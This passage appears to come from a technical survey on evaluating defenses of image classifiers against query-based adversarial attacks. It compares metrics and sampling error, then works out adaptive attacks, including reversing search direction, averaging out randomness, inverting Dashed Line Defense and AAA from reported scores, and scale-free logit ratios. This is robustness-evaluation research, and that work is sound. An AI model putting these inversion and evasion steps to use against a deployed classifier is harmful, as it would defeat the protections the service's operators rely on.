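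Suppose a defense changes the model's label from right to wrong on 3% of the pictures and from wrong to right on another 3%. Clean accuracy stays the same, but 6% of the labels have changed, so label agreement is 94%. Agreement is lower if the defense also replaces some wrong labels with other wrong labels.

More generally, let $a$ be the share of pictures that become wrong, $b$ the share that become right, and $c$ the share that move between wrong labels. Then

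$$\text{change in accuracy} = b - a, \qquad \text{label agreement} = 1 - a - b - c.$$

A change in accuracy proves that some labels changed, but an unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that none did.

AAA's net gain of six correct pictures in 10,000 on CIFAR-10 shows only that its labels agree with the undefended model's on at most 99.94% of pictures. AAA may have corrected six labels and changed no others, or corrected 106 and made 100 wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to randomness, although they describe AAA as deterministic. AAA's approximate optimizer seems a more likely cause.

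Javeri and colleagues found that AAA lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but didn't lower it for a vision transformer. They tested 1,000 pictures per dataset, so the drops are net losses of one and three correctly classified pictures. These losses show that the method sometimes changes a label. They don't contradict Chen and colleagues' results for the linear version, because Javeri and colleagues used the sine version with shorter intervals than the default.

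Label agreement is easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require knowing the correct labels. An operator can run the base model and the defended system on a day's real queries and count the mismatches. An evaluator should also count mismatches on the pictures that an attack sends, because a claim of label preservation on all inputs covers them too, and many of them lie near the decision boundary, where clean pictures are rare. For Random Logit Scaling or Dashed Line Defense, even one mismatch would indicate a bug.

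Fu and colleagues report the 26 and 42 errors that Random Noise Defense caused on WideResNet-50 without an attack as accuracies of 97.4% and 95.8%. These figures measure how well the model tolerates random noise, and are the noise accuracy from the second section, restricted to pictures that the model gets right without noise. MaxViT-T does somewhat better, with 98.6% and 97.5%.

In a sample like this, the model labels every picture correctly before the noise is added, so clean accuracy equals label agreement and there are no errors for the noise to correct. Chen and colleagues tested the same defense on all pictures, so their figures include such corrections. Accuracy fell from 94.78% to 91.05% on CIFAR-10, and from 77.11% to 75.32% for WideResNet-50 on ImageNet.

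### Calibration error

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The evaluator sorts the pictures into bins by top probability, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

Bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ pictures, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of them that the model gets right, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average top probability.

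Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures, which are split into two bins by confidence. The first bin has 80 pictures with an average confidence of 0.95, and the model gets 72 right, or 90%, so the gap is 0.05. The second has 20 pictures with an average confidence of 0.60, and the model gets 14 right, or 70%, so the gap is 0.10. Both gaps are absolute values, so overconfidence in the first bin doesn't cancel underconfidence in the second. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the pictures gives a calibration error of $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.06$, or 6%.

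The top three rows of this table come from Chen and colleagues. The rest come from Dashtbani and colleagues, who averaged five runs on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Defense | Model and data | Calibration error without defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, linear | WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 3.52% | 2.46% |
| AAA, linear | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 5.42% | 4.30% |
| AAA, linear | ResNeXt-101, ImageNet | 8.37% | 7.38% |
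| AAA, sine | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.68% | 2.20% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.68% | 4.01% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.68% | 4.48% |

AAA improves calibration in every row, but the comparison favors it because tuning a temperature would also improve many undefended models. A fairer baseline would be the base model with its own tuned temperature. When Chen and colleagues varied the settings, stronger protection generally came with higher calibration error, so the improvement probably comes from the calibration step rather than the misleading scores.

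Dashtbani and colleagues report that Random Logit Scaling raises the error by 1.3 percentage points with the narrower range and 1.8 with the wider one (written as 1.3% and 1.8%). The undefended error is 2.68%, so these are relative increases of about half and two thirds. They also write that input noise raises the error more, which is true at a noise level of 0.02 (4.54%) but not at 0.01 (3.02%).

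The calibration error is 4.48% because factors of up to 1,000 push nearly every top probability close to 1. A model that is always 100% confident has a calibration error equal to its error rate, and this ResNet-18 is wrong on 4.47% of the test pictures. Its confidence scores have become almost useless, but the calibration error looks modest because the model is so accurate.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful scores either. In the example with 100 pictures, the model gets 86 right, so the calibration error would be zero if the service reported a confidence of 0.86 for every picture. But users couldn't tell from those scores which predictions were more likely to be wrong.

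### Score distance

Score distance compares the original probabilities $p$ with the returned probabilities $p'$ for each picture. Papers use two versions:

$$d_1 = \sum_i |p'_i - p_i|, \qquad d_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (p'_i - p_i)^2}$$

The invented cat picture has probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. If Random Logit Scaling doubles its logits, the probabilities become 0.95, 0.05 and 0.00. The changes are 0.15, 0.13 and 0.02, so $d_1$ is about 0.3 and $d_2$ about 0.2. Half of $d_1$, here 0.15, is the total probability that moves between labels. $d_1$ and $d_2$ are largest, at 2 and about 1.414, when all the probability moves from one label to another.

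Dashtbani and colleagues measured $d_2$ for a ResNet-18 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Javeri and colleagues measured $d_1$ on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Defense | Average $d_2$, CIFAR-10 | Largest $d_2$, CIFAR-10 | Average $d_1$, ImageNet | Largest $d_1$, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Noise Defense, 0.01 | 0.033 | 1.354 | 0.11 | 1.03 |
| Boundary Defense, noise of 1.0 | 0.024 | 1.075 | 0.26 | 1.77 |
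| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0.022 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 1.74 |
| AAA, sine | – | – | 0.28 | 1.60 |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | – | – | 0.58 | 1.25 |

On average, Gradient Confusion Defense moved 0.29 of the probability between labels, about twice AAA's 0.14. Its smallest distance was 0.07, while the other four defenses left at least one picture practically unchanged. Its largest distance was lower than most of the others', as expected from a defense that caps the total change.

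Random Logit Scaling distorts scores less than input noise on CIFAR-10, but three times as much on ImageNet. The two papers used different distances and models, but the dataset probably matters most. A CIFAR-10 model is already almost certain about most pictures, so scaling up the logits barely changes its probabilities. An ImageNet model spreads its probability over more labels, so there is more room for distortion. A distance measured on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to the distortion users of a larger classifier would see.

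The maximum $d_2$ is useful for defenses that can change the label, because a low average can include large changes on individual pictures. At a noise level of 0.02, Random Noise Defense had an average $d_2$ of 0.087 on CIFAR-10, but its maximum was 1.413, almost the largest value possible. This means that on at least one clean picture, the system switched from near-certainty about one label to near-certainty about another.

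If users act on a threshold, as in the clinic example, the number of pictures that cross it matters more than either distance.

### Accuracy under attack and success rate

The attack success rate covers only pictures the model classified correctly before the attack, while accuracy under attack may cover all pictures. If $A_0$ is the clean accuracy and $A$ the accuracy under attack, both measured on all pictures, the success rate is $1 - A/A_0$. If $A$ is measured only on pictures the model initially classified correctly, the success rate is $1 - A$.

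The table below shows Chen and colleagues' results for Square Attack on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. The last column applies the formula to their figures.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries | Success rate at 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 39.38% | 0.09% | 99.9% |
| Random Noise Defense | 91.05% | 60.83% | 49.15% | 46.0% |
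| AAA, linear | 94.84% | 81.36% | 80.59% | 15.0% |

The attack success rate can make a defense that damages clean accuracy look better than it is. Random Noise Defense loses 3.73 points of accuracy before the attack begins, and the success rate excludes those pictures from its denominator. The loss is 46.0% by that measure, but 48.1% when measured against the 94.78% of pictures that the base model gets right. The difference is small here, but if a defense caused half of the clean pictures to be misclassified, the attack could still have a low success rate on the other half. Using the pictures that the base model gets right as the denominator for every defense avoids this problem, which is one reason to store the base model's labels at the start.

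When evaluators run several attacks, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends counting a picture as broken if any of the attacks broke it. Many papers instead report the highest success rate of any single attack, which can be much lower. Javeri and colleagues tested Gradient Confusion Defense on a vision transformer with two adaptive attacks, which succeeded on 24.04% and 30.12% of the pictures, and reported 30.12% as the worst case. An attacker who tried both would succeed on between 30.12% of the pictures, if the stronger attack broke every picture that the weaker one did, and 54.16%, if no picture was broken by both. The exact rate can only be calculated from the results for individual pictures.

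### Why the average number of queries can fall

The average number of queries normally covers successful attacks only, so it can fall sharply when a defense improves.

Suppose four pictures take 5, 15, 80 and 300 queries to attack, an average of 100. A defense then stops the attack on the two hardest pictures and has no effect on the other two. The success rate drops from 100% to 50%. The average drops from 100 to 10 because it now includes only the two successful attacks, which still take 5 and 15 queries.

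The published results show the same effect:

| Defense and model | Success rate, undefended | Success rate, defended | Average queries, undefended | Average queries, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 100% | 43.05% | 115 | 92 |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 100% | 48.52% | 74 | 14 |
| Gradient Confusion Defense, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 99.38% | 30.71% | 112 | 11 |

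All three rows are for Square Attack under the maximum norm. The stripes it starts with cause many models to misclassify immediately, before a score-changing defense can mislead the search. This explanation fits Chen and colleagues' results with AAA, where accuracy fell by 13.48 points in the first 100 queries and only 0.77 points in the next 2,400. The average can also rise when many attacks succeed late. For Random Logit Scaling with the narrower range of 0.5 to 10, it rose from 115 to 735 on the same ResNet-18.

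A more useful number is the total cost per adversarial picture, including the queries that the attacker wastes on failures. With success rate $s$, average queries per success $q$ and query budget $Q$, it is

$$\frac{s\,q + (1-s)\,Q}{s}.$$

For Gradient Confusion Defense with a query budget of 1,000, the query count rises from about 119 to about 2,270, a factor of 19, while the published average falls by a factor of ten.

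That calculation assumes an attacker who spends the full query budget on every failure. Since successes take only 11 queries on average, at least 80% of them must come within 56 queries. An attacker who gave up on each picture after 56 queries would still succeed on about a quarter of the pictures, using fewer than 230 queries per success. The defense is much better at protecting particular pictures than at increasing the number of queries needed by an attacker who will accept any picture. A curve of accuracy against query count would show this directly, so it is better than an average.

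### Sampling error

If a system classifies a share $p$ of all possible pictures correctly under attack, the result on a random sample of $n$ pictures has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 60% measured on 1,000 pictures has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±3 points. The 60.9% for Dashed Line Defense could easily be 58% or 64% on another sample. With 10,000 pictures, the interval shrinks to about ±1 point. A table that reports two decimals from 1,000 pictures shows far more precision than the experiment has.

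*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a study of defenses that clean up the images an AI agent receives, reports sample sizes and intervals with its accuracies. One defense has a clean accuracy of 90.00% on 200 inputs (interval 85.75% to 93.75%). Under an attack that doesn't take the defense into account, its accuracy is 87.5% on 60 inputs (interval 79.2% to 94.2%). The intervals show that a difference of five points between two such figures might be chance.

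The error in the difference between two accuracies is smaller when both systems are tested on the same pictures, because only pictures with different outcomes contribute to it. In an invented example, two defenses score 60% and 57% under attack on the same 1,000 pictures. If 35 pictures are classified correctly only with the first defense and 5 only with the second, the difference is 3 points, give or take 1.2. With separate samples of 1,000 pictures, the margin would be 4.3 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* compares its defense with a version that lacks one component. The two clean accuracies each have intervals about eight points wide, but the interval for their difference runs only from −1.75 to 1.25 points.

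These intervals account only for the uncertainty from the choice of pictures. An evaluator can check how much the result depends on the attack's random choices by running the attack again with different seeds. A weak attack overestimates accuracy under attack, and using more pictures narrows the interval without correcting the overestimate.

### When a random defense gives one wrong answer

When a defense adds random noise to the input, the standard attack loop may stop at an image that the system nearly always classifies correctly, because the loop ends after a single negative margin. The evaluator could count any wrong answer as a success, submit the final image once more and use that answer, or submit it many times and use the majority answer.

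The choice of rule can determine the result. In the earlier example, input noise changes the label of the tabby picture on 16% of queries. An attacker who submits the unaltered picture ten times has a better than 80% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The same picture would count as a successful attack 16% of the time if judged by a single fresh query, and almost never if judged by the majority of many answers. With a query budget of 10,000, the "any wrong answer" rule would probably count any picture with an error rate above 0.03% as a successful attack.

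*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this weakness the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker needs only one misclassification and can resubmit the same input with little effort. If the system is right with probability $p$ on each independent query, it is right on all $N$ queries with probability $p^N$. If $p$ is 0.9 for every picture, accuracy is 90% on the first try, but only 35% of pictures are classified correctly on all ten tries. A version of the same defense that reuses one fixed draw of noise also has an accuracy of about 90%, and repeated queries don't lower it.

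They tested this with randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. They ran a classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture, divided the results into groups of $n$, and treated the majority label in each group as one prediction. This let them estimate how often the random defense would be wrong on each picture. For comparison, they fixed the random seed so that the defense used the same noise for every prediction. The random version was less robust for every group size they tried, including 100, the number of copies used in the original defense. Its accuracy kept falling as the attacker made more attempts, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed flat.

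Lucas and colleagues state that the random version can never do better than a fixed draw on any individual picture. This is too strong, because a fixed draw may be wrong every time on a picture that most draws get right. The inequality does hold on average over pictures, which is enough for their conclusion.

They then asked whether randomness helps against an attacker with full access to the model. For randomized smoothing, the random and fixed versions were about equally robust once the defense used five or more noisy copies. The result was less clear for DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Under projected gradient descent, DiffPure kept 88% accuracy in its original random form, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% with a single pattern. Lucas and colleagues took this as evidence that most of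 the robustness comes from the denoising. But an evaluator who tested only the random version could credit the model with 21 points of accuracy that disappear when the noise is fixed.

Later estimates for DiffPure vary even more. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, list several for CIFAR-10. The original evaluation gave 70.64%. A stronger attack that averaged over the noise and used full gradients reduced this to 46.84%, and an evaluation that removed the randomness from the attacker's problem gave 16.8%. They divide measured robustness into a part that remains when the randomness is fixed and a part that arises because randomness misdirects the attack, and they note that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness. The 67% from Lucas and colleagues and the 16.8% both come from tests with controlled randomness, so fixing the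 noise isn't enough to make an evaluation reliable if the attack is weak.

Later work agrees with Lucas and colleagues on resubmission. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that a single evaluation per input underestimates the risk, so they evaluate each input repeatedly. *DiffBreak* (2024) calls classification from a single random purification invalid and proposes a majority vote over several purified copies. The vote partly improved robustness, but a stronger attack defeated that version too.

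Voting makes simple resubmission take many more attempts to succeed, but doesn't eliminate it. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of 11 independent answers is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. An attacker who resubmits the picture 1,000 times still has a 26% chance of getting at least one wrong label. Voting this way also multiplies the defender's computation by 11.

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible and otherwise testing a deterministic version alongside the random one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* similarly recommends fixing the randomness first and confirming that the attack works, because an attack that fails even then is probably faulty. A deterministic version also allows a brute-force check. Lucas and colleagues search a grid of points in a small one- to six-dimensional slice of the space around a picture and compare the errors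 they find with those that projected gradient descent finds in the same slice.

k-Winners-Take-All is a defense known to make gradient attacks miss errors. Against it, a single run of projected gradient descent found errors for only 63% of the pictures that at least one search method had shown to be vulnerable, while the grid search found them for 95%. On an undefended model, projected gradient descent found errors for 92% and the grid search for 98%. The grid search uses only labels, so a defense that changes only the scores can't affect its results.

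An evaluator should report how accuracy changes when the same picture is resubmitted, for example after 1, 10 and 100 tries, so that readers can apply the rule for a successful attack that fits their system. A door lock may open after one wrong label, while a service that checks every upload several times may use only the majority label. Random Logit Scaling doesn't need this test, because resubmitting a picture never changes its label.

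## Adapting the attack to the defense

Researchers have broken most published defenses against adversarial examples, usually by designing an attack for the particular defense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* explained in 2019 that the original tests had looked so good because researchers had tuned every existing attack against older defenses. An unchanged attack could easily fail against a new defense, even if that defense removed no adversarial examples. Fu and colleagues trace the history from 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke many defenses that only obscured the model's gradients. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues set out general principles for adaptive attacks. Most of this work assumed full access to the model, and adaptive query attacks received much less attention.

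*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises evaluators to ask why a defense stops existing attacks, and then to build an attack that avoids the obstacle. For a defense that changes scores, an evaluator can split this advice into several smaller questions.

### Can the attacker change the search rule?

AAA's linear version makes the reported margin rise when the true margin falls, so an attacker who knows this can search for a higher reported margin. In the Square Attack run on the cat picture, the linear version's targets were 5.1 for the stripes, 4.9 with the harmful square near the top left and 5.6 with the useful square over the ear. This attacker rejects the harmful square and keeps the useful one. The next square, over the muzzle, changes the label to "dog".

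According to Fu and colleagues, a reviewer's comments revealed this weakness, and the designers responded with the sine version. Chen and colleagues then tested both versions on CIFAR-10 against attackers who search in both directions and attackers who search only in the opposite one. The table gives accuracy after 100 queries with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

| Attack | No defense | AAA, linear | AAA, sine |
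|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 39.38% | 81.36% | 78.34% |
| Search in both directions | 57.09% | 62.91% | 76.69% |
| Search in the opposite direction | 94.78% | 57.31% | 76.41% |

The sine version lost less than two points, and Chen and colleagues concluded that defenders could easily mitigate even adaptive attacks.

The sine curve stops an attacker who only searches in one direction. With the default settings, as the true margin falls from about 7.7 to 4.3, the reported margin falls too. It then rises as the true margin falls from 4.3 to 1.7, and falls again after that. An attacker who starts at a true margin of 7 and tries to lower the reported margin gets stuck at 4.3, where the reported margin is about 0.2 and every small step raises it. But an attacker who switches to raising the reported margin at that point can reach a true margin of 1.7, then switch back to lowering it and reach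 the decision boundary.

Two groups published attacks of this kind in 2026. Fu and colleagues' attack reverses the direction after 23 iterations without progress, a threshold they chose to favor the attacker. The Pendulum attack, by Dashtbani and colleagues, reverses it after 5 or 10. The next table shows how reversal affected accuracy in Fu and colleagues' tests, which used ImageNet, a maximum-norm budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary Square Attack and the second is for the version with reversal.

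| Model | No defense | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% → 5.9% | 73.4% → 22.2% | 52.4% → 36.8% | 72.3% → 71.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% → 6.9% | 79.9% → 17.5% | 61.7% → 41.5% | 76.4% → 77.7% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% → 39.1% | 91.9% → 40.6% | 70.5% → 56.3% | 91.0% → 90.9% |

Dashtbani and colleagues attacked AAA-sine on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with the same perturbation budget and up to 10,000 queries. Square Attack alone succeeded on 45.8% of the pictures. Adding Pendulum raised this to 74.9% when the attack reversed after 5 failures and to 81.4% when it reversed after 10. Javeri and colleagues found a smaller effect on an ImageNet vision transformer with only 1,000 queries, where success against AAA-sine rose from 26.7% to 40.5%.

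These experiments used different models, data and budgets, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Dashtbani and colleagues also ran AAA with intervals of 4 instead of the default 6, and shorter intervals are easier to escape. But the query budget probably explains much of the difference between their result and Chen and colleagues'. With the threshold of 10, Pendulum's successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average. An attacker who waits for 23 failures before each reversal can reverse at most four times in 100 queries.

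Giving an attack more queries doesn't help much unless its search rule also changes. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests at several query budgets, the attack's success rate against AAA-sine was 44.0% at 1,000 queries and 46.2% at 10,000.

Reversal takes many queries because an attacker at a low point in the reported margin can't tell which direction leads to the boundary. At a true margin of 4.3, steps towards the boundary and steps away from it both raise the reported margin, so an uphill search may lead the attacker back to where it started. Reversal also wastes queries when there is no defense, as the results for the undefended MaxViT-T show.

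Dashed Line Defense withstands reversal because its curve switches branches every 0.12 logits, so an attack has no long slope to follow in either direction. When Fu and colleagues widened these intervals, the defense behaved more like AAA and reversal worked much better. Against the standard version, an attack that sometimes accepts a worse-looking proposal, as in simulated annealing, was more effective than reversal.

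### Can the attacker average out the randomness?

If a defense draws new random numbers for every query, an attacker can send each proposal $k$ times and average the answers. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. The random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, while the number of queries per proposal grows in proportion to $k$.

Random Logit Scaling with factors between 0.5 and 10 multiplies the logits by 5.25 on average. The standard deviation is 52% of that average for a single factor and 17% for the mean of ten factors. In the cat example, the true margins of 0.9 for the stripes and 0.4 with the square over the ear become about 4.7 and 2.1 on average. An attacker who averages ten answers gets their order wrong only about once in a thousand comparisons. For the closer margins of 0.9 and 1.1, the attacker still gets the order wrong about 20% of the time.

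Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging with Square Attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. They allowed 1,000 iterations for every value of $k$, so the number of queries grows from 1,000 to 10,000 across the first three columns of results. The last column comes from their main experiment, in which the attacker sends each proposal once and can use up to 10,000 queries.

| Defense | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | No averaging, 10,000 queries |
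|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 59.9% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 43.1% |
| Random Noise Defense, 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| Random Noise Defense, 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 79.0% |
| Boundary Defense, noise of 1.0 | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 66.2% |
| Randomized Feature Defense | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 70.9% |

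Averaging makes each iteration more useful, and the success rate rises with $k$ against every defense. But with a limit of 10,000 queries, trying more proposals worked at least as well as averaging against both versions of Random Logit Scaling. The $k=10$ column is therefore weak evidence that Random Logit Scaling resists adaptive attacks.

With more averaging, at $k=25$, the attack succeeded on 62.5% of images with the narrower range and 75.7% with the wider one. At $k=100$, it succeeded on 74.1% and 73.2%. Dashtbani and colleagues report these figures in an appendix and correctly point out that their defense still does better than the others, but 75.7% is much higher than the 42.5% in the main text.

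They also argue that a wider range of factors forces the attacker to average more answers, but this is barely true if the attacker sees logits. The standard deviation of a factor is 52% of its mean for the narrower range and 58% for the wider one, and it can't go above 58% however high the upper limit is. An attacker could also do better by keeping the largest reported margin instead of averaging, because the largest of ten factors from the narrower range has a relative standard deviation of only 9%, about half that of the ten factors' mean.

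Qin and colleagues suggested that averaging more than ten answers has little extra effect against input noise. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, averaged 50 and found Random Noise Defense much more vulnerable. They propose rotating each picture by a random angle, or cropping and resizing it at random. On a ResNet-18, rotation kept accuracy 4.6 percentage points higher than noise did when the attack averaged 50 answers. The advantage was 0.9 points with ten answers, though that test used a ResNet-50.

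Ali and colleagues also changed the stopping rule. The first wrong answer may be due to the noise, so their attacker continues past it and keeps lowering the margin for the full number of iterations. Under this attack, the random transformations beat noise by more than 8 points on CIFAR-10 and about 16 on ImageNet.

Repeated queries also expose the random version of Dashed Line Defense, which is why Fu and colleagues make the fixed version the default. An attacker can resend a picture until both branches have appeared, and then minimize the larger answer, which always rises and falls with the true margin. They put the expected cost at five queries when each branch has a probability of 0.5, using the formula $1 + 1/(p(1-p))$. The correct figure is three. The first query reveals one branch. If it is the upper one, which has probability $p$, the lower one takes another $1/(1-p)$ queries on average.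 If it is the lower one, the upper one takes another $1/p$. The expected total is

$$1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1,$$

which is 3 at $p = 0.5$. The attack is therefore even cheaper than Fu and colleagues estimate, which strengthens their case for the fixed version.

### Can the attacker invert the map?

The fixed version has a more basic weakness. Its two branches never produce the same reported margin for different true margins, so one answer is enough to work out the true one. In an interval that starts at $b$, the remainder $q$ runs from 0 up to, but not including, $\tau$. The branches therefore cover these ranges:

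$$b + h\tau \;\le\; \ell_{\text{upper}} \;<\; b + \tau, \qquad\qquad b \;<\; \ell_{\text{lower}} \;\le\; b + h\tau.$$

They meet only at $b + h\tau$, where both stand for a true margin of exactly $b$. An attacker who sees a reported margin $r$ can undo the defense in three steps:

1. Find $b$, the largest multiple of $\tau$ that does not exceed $r$, and set $s = r - b$.
2. If $s \ge h\tau$, the answer came from the upper branch, so $q = (s - h\tau)/(1-h)$. Otherwise it came from the lower branch, and $q = (h\tau - s)/h$.
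3. The true margin is $b + q$.

With $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, a true margin of 8 appears as 9.2 on the upper branch and 7.2 on the lower. For 9.2, $b$ is 6 and $s$ is 3.2, which is above 1.8, so $q = 1.4/0.7 = 2$. For 7.2, $s$ is 1.2, which is below 1.8, so $q = 0.6/0.3 = 2$. Both calculations recover the true margin of 8. The attacker doesn't need to know which strips belong to which branch, so the same steps work on the random version with a single query.

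If the recovered margins are exact, an attacker who feeds them to ordinary Square Attack makes the same decisions as on the undefended model and ends with the same images. Accuracy should then fall to the undefended figures of 1.6% for WideResNet-50, 3.1% for RegNet-Y and 15.1% for MaxViT-T, whereas the worst cases Fu and colleagues report are 60.9% or higher. This is a deduction from the published formulas, and Fu and colleagues do not test it in the paper or its appendices. It assumes that the attacker knows $\tau$ and $h$ and that the service returns scores with enough digits to recover the margins.

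The first assumption is easy to meet if the operator uses the published defaults. Otherwise the attacker can estimate the parameters. Where the curve switches branches, the reported margin jumps by

$$\ell_{\text{upper}} - \ell_{\text{lower}} = (1-h)\,q + h\,q = q,$$

so each jump reveals the remainder at that point (9.2 − 7.2 = 2 in the example). By moving from one picture to another in small steps, the attacker can watch the jumps grow towards $\tau$ and then start again from zero. The slopes between jumps alternate in the ratio $(1-h)$ to $-h$, which gives $h$. The attacker has to do this only once per system, because the parameters are the same for every picture.

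Limited precision is a more serious obstacle. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker computes the reported margin as the logarithm of the ratio of the top probability to the second. The cat picture has a true margin of 1.5 and a reported margin of 2.85. From probabilities rounded to four decimals, the attacker recovers a true margin of 1.50, and from two decimals about 1.62. But at a reported margin of 9.2, the second probability is at most about 0.0001, so with four decimals the attacker can't distinguish true margins between roughly 7.4 and 9.0. Rounding makes the inversion harder for confident predictions, but predictions become less confident as an attack progresses.

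AAA's linear version is easier still to undo, at least on paper. With $\alpha = 1$, it reflects the true margin about the midpoint $c$ of its interval. The result normally stays in the same interval, so a second reflection restores the original:

$$2c - (2c - \ell) = \ell.$$

A true margin of 8 has a target of 10, and applying the formula to 10 gives 8. Applying the formula twice recovers every true margin except exact multiples of $\tau$, because their reflections land in the next interval. This too is a deduction about the ideal curve. The real defense also calibrates the confidence, which pulls the reported margin away from its target. If calibration lowers the cat picture's reported margin from 4.5 to 4.0, the attacker recovers 2.0 instead of 1.5. An attack that only compares proposals can tolerate such errors as long as they are similar for similar pictures.

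The sine version resists this approach better because several true margins produce the same reported margin. With the default settings, a reported margin of 3 could come from a true margin of 0.59, 3 or 5.41. Dashed Line Defense does much better than AAA-sine against direction reversal, but it lacks this ambiguity because the branches of its curve have separate ranges.

### Does some function of the scores survive?

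An attacker who can't invert a defense may still find a quantity that the defense leaves unchanged. Random Logit Scaling multiplies every logit by the same factor $m$, so the factor cancels out in a ratio of two gaps:

$$\frac{m z_1 - m z_2}{m z_1 - m z_3} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

Here $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the three highest logits. For the cat picture, they are 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5, so the ratio is 1.5/3.5, or 0.43. The ratio stays at 0.43 if the defense halves the logits (0.75/1.75) or multiplies them by five (7.5/17.5).

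For an attack, the numerator should be the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit, so that the ratio is negative when the attack succeeds. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, already includes a loss with this property, called the difference-of-logits ratio.

Suppose the logits in the Square Attack run are 3.6, 2.7 and 0.6 for the stripes, 3.7, 2.6 and 0.6 with the square near the top left, and 3.4, 3.0 and 0.6 with the square over the ear. Dividing the gap between the first and second logits by the gap between the first and third gives ratios of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.14. The attacker therefore keeps only the square over the ear, whatever factors the defense draws. With one query per proposal, this attacker makes no mistakes due to the random factors. An attacker who averages queries instead would need about 55 per picture before a 10% difference in the margin equals one standard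 error.

The ratio can also mislead an attacker, because it can change when the margin doesn't. If the third logit of the striped picture fell from 0.6 to −0.4 and nothing else changed, the ratio would drop from 0.30 to 0.225, but the picture would be no closer to the boundary. Dividing the margin by the standard deviation of all the logits would also cancel $m$, and the result would depend less on any one label.

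How well an attack with a scale-free objective works has to be tested, and Dashtbani and colleagues report no such test. They argue that their defense also works against attacks with substitute objectives, because it corrupts the scores that all of them rely on. The ratio is a counterexample, because it has the same value with or without the defense. An evaluator can therefore test the attack on the undefended model. Given the same random choices, it ends at the same picture as it would with Random Logit Scaling.

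The attacker doesn't need to know the range of factors but does need usable numbers from the service. In Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, the service returns the scaled logits, which is ideal for the attacker. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can use the logarithms of their ratios, but large factors push the smaller probabilities to zero. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, this happens to the cat picture's third probability when $m$ exceeds about 30. With the range from 0.5 to 1,000, only about 3% of answers would be usable, so each proposal would take about 34 queries. With the range from 0.5 to 10, all answers would be usable unless the service rounded the probabilities.

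Dashed Line Defense also leaves some logits unchanged, because Fu and colleagues alter only the top one. The cat picture's "dog" and "truck" logits are still 2.5 and 0.5, as in the base model. An attacker who knows neither $\tau$ nor $h$ could therefore try to raise the "dog" logit relative to the average logit of the other labels below the top. This would be a cruder guide than the true margin, because the "cat" logit might rise too.

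Gradient Confusion Defense reveals less. On ImageNet, it searches over 20 of the 1,000 probabilities and then usually divides all 1,000 by the same sum, which preserves the ratios among the other 980. But the 20 probably include those of the top two labels, which matter most to an attacker.

Switching to another objective isn't enough if the new one depends on the same distorted scores. Chen and colleagues applied AAA to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and attacked it using the margin in logits, the margin in probabilities and the cross-entropy. After 2,500 queries, accuracy was 82.9%, 82.7% and 82.6%, respectively. None of these objectives is designed to undo AAA's changes to the scores.

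### Does the adapted attack beat the ordinary one?

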